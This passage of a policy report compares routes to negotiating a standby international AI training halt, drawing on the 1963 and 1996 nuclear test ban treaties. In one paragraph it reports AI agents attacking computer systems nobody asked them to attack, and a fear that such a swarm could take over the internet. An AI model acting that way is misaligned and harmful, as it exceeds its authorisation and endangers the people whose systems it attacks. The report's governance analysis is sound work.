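# Bilateral-first and multilateral-first paths to a standby AI halt agreement

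## What a standby AI halt agreement is, and the orders in which it could be negotiated

A standby AI halt agreement is a treaty text that states negotiate in advance and leave inactive until they decide to use it. Once active, it would stop or strictly limit the training of AI systems more capable than existing ones. No such agreement exists yet. The United States and China could negotiate one alone, a handful of states with the most advanced AI and chips could do so, or the talks could be open to every state that wants to take part. The choice affects how soon a text could be ready, whether other governments would accept it, and whether capable states would stay outside.

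### What a halt would stop

In this report, a halt is a binding stop or strict cap on the training of more capable frontier systems, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. During training, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, usually on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People could keep using finished models during a halt.

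Drafters usually set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations that the chips may perform in one training run. A thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips, working at the efficiency typical of large runs, perform about 10^24 operations in a month. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, its 2023 model, and, more speculatively, about 7 × 10^25 for GPT-5 in 2025. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit any run above 10^24 operations, including a repeat of GPT-4's training.

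A limit on computing is attractive mainly because inspectors can find and count chips, but computing is a poor measure of capability. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) points out that such a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amounts developers now commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep getting more from the same number of operations. This is a problem for any treaty, and a bigger one for an agreement held in reserve. A limit that looks strict when it is drafted will permit stronger systems two years later, so somebody must have the power to change it.

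### Why write the text before anyone has decided to halt

The main argument for preparing a halt agreement in advance is that treaties often take years, so governments that start drafting only after something has frightened them may not have enough time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Scher and colleagues want a halt ready for when the political will appears, and they concede that it has not appeared yet.

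Amodei's proposal is milder than a halt. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and coordination with authoritarian governments is the last of his three steps. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that is closer to the standby idea, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask it to slow anything down yet.

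No company wants to slow down alone, which is the dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Governments reason the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A standby agreement addresses part of this problem because neither country has to stop training while the agreement is dormant, and the halt would bind both on the same day. Signing the agreement wouldn't guarantee that China or the United States would actually stop on that day, so inspections would be needed to check.

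A standby halt agreement differs from an ordinary halt treaty in that the halt takes effect only when it is activated under rules fixed in the text. Drafters have to settle who makes that decision, on what evidence, and how many days developers then have to shut down their runs. Settling who decides is hard. If both states must agree, each can veto the halt, and the standby text saves little besides drafting time. If either can activate it alone, each gives its rival the power to halt its AI industry, although the state that activates the halt also stops its own developers.

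Inspectors need to know where the chips are before a halt is ordered, and finding them takes time. A serious standby agreement would therefore have chip registers, inspection rights and contact points operating while the halt itself was still inactive.

### The life of a treaty

Negotiators first agree on a text, either by vote or under a consensus rule, which lets any participating state block a decision. Governments then sign it. For most major treaties, signing declares an intention to join. The signatory must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but does not yet have to carry out its terms. That duty follows from ratification, the formal consent a state gives after completing its domestic procedure. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. This requirement has blocked or delayed many treaties that presidents had signed.

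Each state sends its ratification to the depositary, the government or international body that keeps the original treaty and collects signatures and ratifications. The treaty becomes binding at entry into force, usually once a set number of states, or every state on a set list, has ratified it. If the treaty uses a list, any state on it can delay or block entry into force for all the others by not ratifying. A state that took no part in concluding the treaty can join later by accession, and it then has the same obligations as the other parties even though it did not help write them.

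States can agree that a treaty binds them on signature alone, or can apply it provisionally while their parliaments deliberate. A government that wanted a halt within weeks would probably use one of these shortcuts.

Changing a treaty is normally slow because a set share of the parties must approve an amendment and many of them must then ratify it at home. Some treaties also let the original parties, which wrote the text and may keep special rights under it, veto amendments. Many treaties put technical details in an annex that the parties can revise more quickly, and the limit on training operations would clearly suit such an annex. Drafters should also say how a state may leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal permits it only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

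### Three orders of negotiation

The possible sequences differ in who writes the text, who may join it and who may change it.

| Order | Who writes the text | Who may join | Who may change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral-first | The United States and China | Other states, by accession, once the two have settled the text | Typically the two original parties, each with a veto |
| Small-coalition-first | A handful of states with the most relevant capability | Other states, by accession, once the coalition has settled the text | Typically the original parties, or a majority that must include them |
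| Multilateral-first | All interested states, together from the start | Every state that negotiated, and latecomers by accession | All parties, under voting or consensus rules they set together |

The MIRI draft is bilateral-first. MIRI's *Summary* describes a US–Chinese agreement that other nations can join later, with a council that controls amendments and at first has only those two members. The classic example of a small coalition is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote before opening it to everyone else. Some arrangements are harder to classify. Finke, for instance, assumes an agreement that China and all the members of NATO sign. Those 33 states are a lot for a small coalition, but they still leave out most of the world.

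The patterns in the last column of the table are typical but not required. Two powers could draft an agreement alone and still give every state that joins later an equal vote on amendments, and a conference of 190 states could produce a treaty that reserves special rights for a few. The choice of who drafts the agreement is separate from the choice of who governs it, although drafting states tend to favor themselves.

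### Four meanings of "ready"

People who say that one route would have a treaty ready sooner can mean any of four things.

1. *Text agreed.* The negotiators have settled the wording, and no government has committed itself.
2. *Text signed.* Governments have declared that they intend to join.
3. *Text in force.* Enough states, or the right ones, have ratified, and the treaty binds them.
4. *Halt able to be activated.* The parties have working rules for activation, know where the relevant chips are, and have the inspectors and domestic laws to stop training soon after the decision.

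A route can reach one stage of an agreement quickly and another slowly. Two governments might agree on a text in a few months but wait years for a legislature to approve it. A large conference might need years to agree on the wording, then collect signatures in a week.

The four dates also don't always arrive in order. Washington and Beijing could build chip registers and exchange inspectors under an informal understanding, and so nearly reach the fourth date before the third. For ordinary treaties, the third date matters most. For a standby halt, the first matters more than usual, because frightened governments that already had an agreed text could sign it and apply it provisionally at once, while governments without one would have to start with the definitions. But the goal is to reach the fourth, and governments with an agreed text but no chip registers would still be weeks or months away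 from it.

### Why the United States and China come up first

American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies trail them by months. The size of the gap is disputed, and it affects what each side would give up in a halt. For public models, four to eight months is a fair estimate for 2026.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and GPT-5.2 the previous December, a lag of six months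 by release date. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, so Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models is somewhat relevant too. It found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026.

Others see almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. The two sets of numbers conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in percent depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, and models tend to cluster near the top on easy tests. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 97.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 98.7% on one set of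 mathematics contest problems, but at 41.7% and 78.0% on a private software test that CAISI had written itself.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, shows the same pattern. It ranked third in the world for general model intelligence that month, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The harder tests and the estimates in months are a better guide than the general ranking because a halt is concerned with the most advanced dangerous capabilities.

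The gap may since have widened. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship model. One of them partly blamed better American defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, which a US rule of 19 November restricts. This evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and Z.ai released a smaller model that same week which it says matches much larger ones. Comparisons of public models also miss part of the American lead, since OpenAI disclosed in September that it had an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra, according to Axios.

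Today's gap may be the wrong measure for a halt. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability comes from American models, through distillation and other channels. An American slowdown would therefore slow China somewhat too, though how much is uncertain, and this gives Bessent less reason to fear being overtaken.

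Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, they estimated that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why so many proposals begin with two countries and almost all of them later bring in others.

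Other states also matter because of their role in making AI chips. MIRI notes that NVIDIA, an American company, designs most AI chips, but TSMC of Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A small coalition that included the suppliers could keep chips from states that refused to join. This would be a non-party measure, meaning a trade limit, sanction or other pressure that an agreement directs at states outside it. China claims Taiwan, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could hardly sign as China's equal.

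Any plan that starts with the great powers faces two objections. The first concerns legitimacy, which is other states' acceptance that those who made a rule had the right to make it. Governments that did not help write the text may refuse it for that reason, even if they like what it contains. The second concerns holdouts, states that stay outside an agreement or delay joining while others are bound. A capable holdout could continue training AI systems while the parties halted.

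## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963: three powers first

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled its text in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963. By 10 October the treaty was in force and 105 other governments had signed it. It is one of the best precedents for having a few powers write a treaty first and invite the rest afterwards, but the process took longer than these dates suggest. The same three governments had already spent more than three years in Geneva trying to write a test ban, and had failed.

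### Geneva, 1958 to 1963

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected power and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Talks began in 1955 in a United Nations subcommittee, but until January 1959 the American and British governments would accept a lasting ban only alongside other disarmament measures.

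In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to verify a test ban. They proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. Burr and Montford report that the scientists expected this network to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three nuclear powers opened negotiations on 31 October, and by early November all of them had stopped testing, although no treaty required it.

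Underground tests were the main obstacle. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In the early 1960s they talked of 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then eight to ten, and eventually seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, usually offered three, and in late 1961 he withdrew that offer for about a year. The two sides also argued over who would staff the monitoring posts, whether the Soviet Union could veto an inspection, and whether one administrator or a committee of three should run the system.

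The gap between three and seven inspections was small, but the dispute was about more than the number. President Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's memoirs, which say that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". New American data also suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought in 1958. That turned out to be wrong, but it hardened the American position.

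The negotiators came closest to a comprehensive test ban in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which a temporary moratorium would cover. They still had to agree on the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, and the leaders could have settled both at their Paris summit in May. That chance ended on 1 May, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

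The informal halt on testing lasted nearly three years, and France never took part in it. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. In May 1961 the Soviet government warned that further French tests might compel it to resume its own. On 30 August it announced that it would resume, although France had not tested again, and it exploded a bomb two days later. American tests restarted within about two weeks. The French tests were probably more an excuse than a cause, since the powers were in a crisis over Berlin and the Soviet military was pressing Khrushchev to test. Still, tests by a capable state outside the halt gave the Soviet Union a pretext for leaving it.

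The three-power conference adjourned in January 1962, and the talks moved to a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The larger committee could not settle the dispute over inspections either. On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a fallback draft that covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where a country could detect another's tests from outside. The Soviet government rejected it.

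The Cuban missile crisis came two months later. As it ended, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about making progress on arms control. By December they were arguing about inspections again. Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four a year, and Kennedy replied that his negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned eight to ten. Dean pointed out that no interpreter had been present at the conversations.

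### Ten days in Moscow

Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, arranged the Moscow talks in private exchanges, and few American officials knew of the talks before Kennedy announced them on 10 June 1963. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* describes a meeting three days after the announcement, at which W. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, was not optimistic about the trip to Moscow. Others at the meeting doubted that a partial ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered the kind of partial ban that his government had rejected the year before.

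On 15 July, the first day in Moscow, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, stated for the record that their governments preferred a full ban but would accept one that left out underground tests as a first step. This limited ban required no inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev also agreed that day to drop France from the Soviet draft, which had named it as an original signatory. This concession was useful because France was not at the talks and would soon refuse to sign.

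The negotiators still disagreed about two clauses of the Western draft. One allowed peaceful nuclear explosions if the parties agreed to them, and the other set out how a party could withdraw. Harriman told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that Kennedy needed a withdrawal clause to get the treaty through the Senate, and he offered to give up the clause on peaceful explosions in return. Harriman wrote in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* that by the evening of 17 July Gromyko appeared to accept the offer.

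Gromyko also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. Harriman and Hailsham answered that they could not commit their allies, and Gromyko eventually stopped making the pact a condition. France came up again a week into the talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Washington told Harriman that if the Soviets made a statement tying the treaty to French conduct, he should say the United States would have to make a similar one about China. The final text mentions neither France nor China. The negotiators initialled it on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

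### Where the speed came from

The most important change between Geneva and Moscow was in what the negotiators were trying to ban. The small number of negotiators cannot be the main reason the Moscow talks succeeded, because the same three powers had met at the Geneva conference in almost continuous session for 39 months without producing a treaty. Eighteen governments then failed over the same issue.

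In 1959, 1961 and 1962, as Burr and Montford note, American governments proposed a ban that exempted underground tests, but Khrushchev rejected the idea outright until the late spring of 1963. Once he accepted it publicly, the three powers agreed on a text in a little over three weeks. The exemption was therefore probably the main reason they agreed so quickly. It was also the treaty's biggest drawback, since both superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests.

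Khrushchev's reasons for changing his mind are less clear. The Cuban crisis made both leaders more interested in an agreement, but eight months of deadlock followed, so fear alone did not produce a treaty. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, then his rival for leadership of the communist world, as the one country refusing to cooperate. This was an opponent's guess made during the talks, but it fits the timing, because Khrushchev's government was quarrelling openly with a Chinese delegation in Moscow that month.

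The August 1962 draft is the closest thing in this case to a standby text. Two governments wrote it while the third was refusing it, and eleven months later it became the basis for a treaty. The Soviets brought their own draft to Moscow, and the delegations went through both article by article, but the State Department's summary lists only the clauses on peaceful explosions and withdrawal as Soviet exceptions to the Western text. Even so, the Western draft probably saved only weeks, since the finished treaty has five short articles that good lawyers could have written quickly. The Geneva talks were more valuable for establishing which tests each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

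The small number of negotiators did help at the end. The Moscow talks were close to bilateral. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department* notes Hailsham's acknowledgment that his instruction was to agree to whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed. Harriman and Gromyko could trade one clause for another in an evening. The talks took ten days, and would have taken longer if French and West German diplomats had been present. France had insisted since 1959 on nuclear disarmament before any test ban. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained to the US defense secretary on the day of the signing that no European country except Britain had been consulted, and objected to the wording of the withdrawal clause. His opening remarks alone lasted 57 minutes, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in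 Germany to the Department of State*.

Governments outside the three-power talks also had some influence. The UN General Assembly had passed a dozen resolutions on testing. According to a United Nations record, Iraq's delegate said in the autumn of 1963 that the eight non-aligned members of the disarmament committee had "paved the way" for the treaty through constant pressure on the nuclear powers. A diplomat's praise for friendly states is weak evidence of what moved Khrushchev. But the committee had kept testing under discussion for 16 months, and many of its members were ready to sign when the text appeared.

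Getting the treaty through the Senate took longer than writing it. Kennedy had invited senators to the signing in Moscow to build support, and he submitted the treaty on 8 August. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September, 47 days later. The heads of the American armed forces supported it on condition that the government kept testing underground and improved its ability to monitor other countries. The three original parties all deposited their ratifications on 10 October, 87 days after the Moscow talks opened.

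### What the five articles do

Article I obliges each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It covers peaceful explosions as well as weapon tests, because nobody could reliably tell them apart. Underground explosions remain legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A second paragraph forbids parties to encourage or take part in prohibited explosions anywhere, so a party may not help a state outside the treaty to test in the atmosphere. This is the closest the text comes to a measure aimed at non-parties, as the treaty has no sanctions or trade limits.

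The treaty provides for no inspectors or secretariat. President Kennedy assured senators in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that it "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". Drafters of an AI halt could copy this approach only if they found some part of AI training that each country could monitor from outside, and a data centre gives off nothing as revealing as fallout.

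Under Article II, any party can propose an amendment, and the depositary governments must call a conference if a third of the parties ask for one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three original parties. It takes effect for every party once a majority has ratified it, again including those three. A state that joined later can therefore be bound by a change it voted against unless it withdraws, and the United States, Britain or Russia can block a change that every other party wants.

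Kennedy's message listed this inequality among the treaty's attractions, because nobody could amend the text without the consent of the United States, including the Senate's. He needed 67 Senate votes, which would have been harder to win for a treaty that a hundred other governments could rewrite. The veto probably helped secure quick American ratification, but it left later parties with less power over amendments.

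Article III opens the treaty to all states and lets those that did not sign before entry into force accede at any time. Only the three original parties had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, so no other state could delay it. Article IV makes the treaty permanent but lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Each party judges this for itself, and *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk telling senators that on this question the United States "need answer to no tribunal".

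### Three depositaries and the governments nobody could agree to recognise

Most treaties then had a single depositary, but the three powers appointed themselves jointly because they disagreed about which governments to recognize. The Soviet Union recognized East Germany as a state, but the United States and Britain did not. The United States recognized the Republic of China, which had governed from Taiwan since losing the civil war in 1949, as the government of all China, but the Soviet Union did not recognize it. A single depositary would have had to accept or refuse each of these governments on behalf of everyone. Adenauer noticed that the earlier Geneva draft had only one depositary, and he saw the change as a way around the East German problem.

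The question of how unrecognised governments could join the treaty nearly spoiled the end of the Moscow talks. In *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25*, Harriman describes a private meeting that began badly. He had sent Gromyko a letter proposing a solution, and Gromyko had replied with one rejecting any ratification by Chiang Kai-shek, the leader in Taiwan. Harriman said that having such a letter on file would make his position in the Senate impossible, because Chiang had strong support there. Both men took their letters back. Hailsham said he was angry that he had not been consulted about the American letter beforehand.

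Gromyko then offered an unwritten understanding. If Chiang sent his ratification to Moscow, the Soviet government would refuse it. If he sent it to Washington and the Americans accepted it, the Soviets would not comment publicly on whether that was legal. The Americans would have the same freedom with regimes they did not recognise. Gromyko was even willing to let Harriman say "x" instead of Taiwan when he explained the matter to senators, as long as both men knew what "x" stood for.

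Governments used the arrangement as intended. By Schwelb's count, 80 of the 105 other signatories signed in all three capitals. The Republic of China signed only in Washington, and East Germany signed only in Moscow. The database of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places the Republic of China's signature in Moscow, which can hardly be right given what Gromyko had said. The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963) reported that when the Soviet government sent London a list that included East Germany, Britain refused to accept that part. West Germany signed on 19 August, after Rusk had visited Bonn to reassure its leaders, and declared that its signature did not imply recognition of East Germany.

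The device left some legal questions open. Hailsham noticed during the negotiations that the depositaries might disagree about the size of a majority, because a government whose ratification counts can vote on amendments. Schwelb cites another objection from the lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger, who argued that a government cannot refuse to treat an entity as a state and also claim that the treaty binds it. Neither problem did much practical harm, because the treaty required its parties only to refrain from testing and set up no council where rival delegations would have to sit together. The United States still regards the authorities on Taiwan as bound, and they say they will comply. A halt agreement that covered Taiwan's chip factories might need a similar device, but unlike the 1963 treaty it would have inspectors, who would have to work with officials in Taipei.

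### Who signed, and who refused

More than 30 governments signed on 8 August, three days after the original parties, and the total reached 108 by 10 October. By Schwelb's count, ten of the 111 UN members had not signed by then: France, Albania, Cyprus, Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the Central African Republic, Congo (Brazzaville), Guinea and Cuba. The State Department's list, however, shows Cyprus signing on 8 August. South Africa acceded on 10 October.

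Some Asian governments hesitated because they did not want to anger China. In August 1963, Time's *Cold War* report on the non-signers named Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia, and predicted that Cuba would eventually sign because it depended on Soviet aid. Nepal, Ceylon and Indonesia signed by the end of the month. Cambodia did not, and neither did Cuba, where Fidel Castro was still angry that Khrushchev had removed the Soviet missiles the previous autumn.

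Ratification was slower. By 20 February 1964, 28 of the later signatories had ratified. Argentina ratified only in 1986, and Pakistan in 1988. These delays did not hold up the treaty, which had been binding on the powers that mattered most since October 1963. It now has 126 parties.

So the charge that three powers had no right to write rules for everyone did not keep many governments away. One reason is that most of them wanted an end to fallout and had been asking for it at the United Nations. Another is that they gave up nothing by joining, as French president Charles de Gaulle pointed out. In Time's *France*, he said that many signatories lacked the means to test anyway, so asking them to stop was like asking someone not to swim across the Channel. The signatures show that states will readily accept a text they did not write when it restricts other states.

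France and China were the two countries with something to give up, and both refused to join. De Gaulle said the treaty would neither slow the arms race nor remove the danger of nuclear war, and proposed four-power talks on dismantling missiles and bombers. He added that France "will not be diverted" from acquiring the weapons the others had, according to a *Cold War* report in Time. French governments had said much the same since 1959, so a seat at the Moscow talks probably would not have changed France's answer.

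The Chinese government attacked both the content of the treaty and the way it was made. On 31 July 1963, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons and a conference of the heads of government of all countries. In Warsaw, China's envoy told the American ambassador that the treaty would consolidate a nuclear monopoly and asked how a few nuclear powers could take such a matter into their own hands, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*.

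This was formally a demand to negotiate multilateral-first, and it suited a government that had been building a bomb since the mid-1950s and was about 14 months from exploding one. But China had reason to think that the treaty was aimed at it. Burr and Montford show that isolating China was a central purpose of Kennedy's test ban policy, and that his advisers discussed joint military action with the Soviets if China kept going. A senior CIA official had correctly warned in October 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to have the leverage to change China's plans. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and its statement that day called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", in the Wilson Center's text (1964).

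By the usual counts, China carried out 22 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France carried out 46 in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. Both then tested only underground, though neither ever joined the treaty. Their combined 68 atmospheric explosions in 16 years compare with 231 by the original parties in the six years to 1958. The treaty therefore achieved most of its public health benefit without the two holdouts, because the countries that had produced most of the fallout were parties to it.

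The original parties could also tolerate holdouts. Kennedy assured the Senate that nothing another power learned from testing could offset America's ability to deter or survive an attack. In 1963 the two superpowers were so far ahead that a newcomer with a few bombs did not force them to resume atmospheric testing. States that halted AI training would be less able to tolerate a holdout only months behind them.

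### The amendment conference of 1991

The treaty's preamble committed the three original parties to keep negotiating towards an end to all nuclear tests, but twenty-five years later they were still testing underground. In August 1988, Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela tried to stop them by proposing an amendment to the treaty that would have extended the ban to every environment.

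Article II let them force a conference if a third of the parties, around 40 states, requested one. The depositaries had received enough requests by late March 1989, but the conference did not open until January 1991, almost two and a half years after the proposal. The United States strongly opposed using the treaty for this purpose and, according to the U.S. Department of State, told all the participants that it would block any attempt to amend it. Britain was also opposed. Either country's vote was enough to defeat the amendment, and the conference adopted none.

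The six sponsors knew the voting rule when they began, so they were probably trying to embarrass the nuclear powers more than to change the text. Their attempt did show how the 1963 bargain had come to work against most of the treaty's members. Most governments had accepted the original parties' veto when the treaty required no sacrifice from them and promised further limits. When they asked for those limits, the same veto that had reassured the US Senate stopped them. The states that wanted a full ban had to seek a separate treaty, which opened for signature in 1996.

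## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996: all states at the table

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty left legal. States negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent body in Geneva, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is still not in force because all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first, and nine have not. The 1963 and 1996 treaties allow an unusually direct comparison of the two routes, although by the 1990s the Cold War was over and seismologists were much better at detecting underground tests.

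### Thirty-two months of talks

The General Assembly backed the negotiations unanimously in December 1993, and the conference's test-ban committee met the next month. Its first chair, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before an April 1995 conference on nuclear non-proliferation, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The committee missed that date by more than a year. A later chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, produced a complete draft on 28 May 1996, a revision on 28 June and a final text on 14 August.

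Not every state was a member of the conference that negotiated the treaty. It had 38 members for most of the talks and expanded to 61 on 17 June 1996, eleven days before Ramaker declared the negotiations over. Israel, whose participation several governments considered essential, became a full member only with that expansion.

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, is the fullest account of the talks. Rebecca Johnson followed the negotiations from Geneva and later interviewed many of the ambassadors. She had also campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, so she is not a neutral judge of the governments that resisted one.

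In her account, the nuclear powers caused much of the delay. France and Britain wanted an exemption for small safety tests until 1995, and China wanted to keep the right to peaceful nuclear explosions until 1996. China and France also kept testing during the talks. China exploded its last device on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium starting the next day. A smaller conference would have had the same disputes, and the three-power talks that began in 1958 had lasted even longer without producing a treaty.

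The United States and China also settled one of the last big disputes on their own. China worried that other states would use on-site inspections to spy on it. After Ramaker had presented the June text as final, the two countries agreed that an inspection would need 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member executive council, and Ramaker put their deal into the text. Other states that asked for changes were told that negotiations were closed. This angered India in particular, and sections of the Indian press concluded that China had got its way because it was a recognised nuclear power.

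### The 44-state clause

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Ramaker included every member of the expanded conference that the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded as having nuclear power or research reactors. The real targets of this seemingly neutral technical test were eight states: the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and three others able to build nuclear weapons (India, Israel and Pakistan).

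Britain, Russia and China insisted on including all eight, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, and Johnson suggests that it may have doubted China would do so without India. Pakistan wanted the treaty to bind India, and Egypt wanted it to bind Israel. British officials also thought a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Pakistan voted for the treaty but refused to sign until India did.

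These governments had a reasonable fear of being bound while a rival stayed free, the same fear that Bessent expressed about pausing AI.

But the list gave every state on it a veto. Many delegations saw this danger, most of them late. Australia and Indonesia suggested requiring 60 ratifications by any states, and Japan suggested 30. The United States wanted all five nuclear powers to ratify, but was willing to let a conference waive the other requirements if the treaty had not entered into force after two years. Mexico called the American condition "multi-hostage taking".

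Ramaker tried several formulas for bringing the treaty into force in the last weeks of the negotiations. His May draft required ratification by the states hosting the main stations of the planned monitoring network. India was one of them until it withdrew its stations on 26 June. On 20 June Ramaker had proposed a fallback. If the listed states had not all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, and any ratifying state could ask for a conference to decide the matter by a two-thirds vote. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected this proposal.

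The discussion ended badly at an evening meeting on 26 June. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, answered that India was no longer a colony. President Clinton then raised the clause with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon. Weston received instructions to be more flexible, but too late to change the text. Article XIV provides for conferences on speeding up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement.

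It is unclear whether Russia would have refused anything weaker. A former State Department official told Johnson about a memo in which Russia proposed that, if the conference had not finished by September, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty themselves and open it to others, as in 1963. The United States wanted a multilateral treaty and did not pursue the proposal. If this recollection is right, Russia would have settled for five states, and the demand Ramaker gave way to was partly a bluff. He apparently never knew of the memo.

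The nine missing states, in the list kept by UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, fall into two groups:

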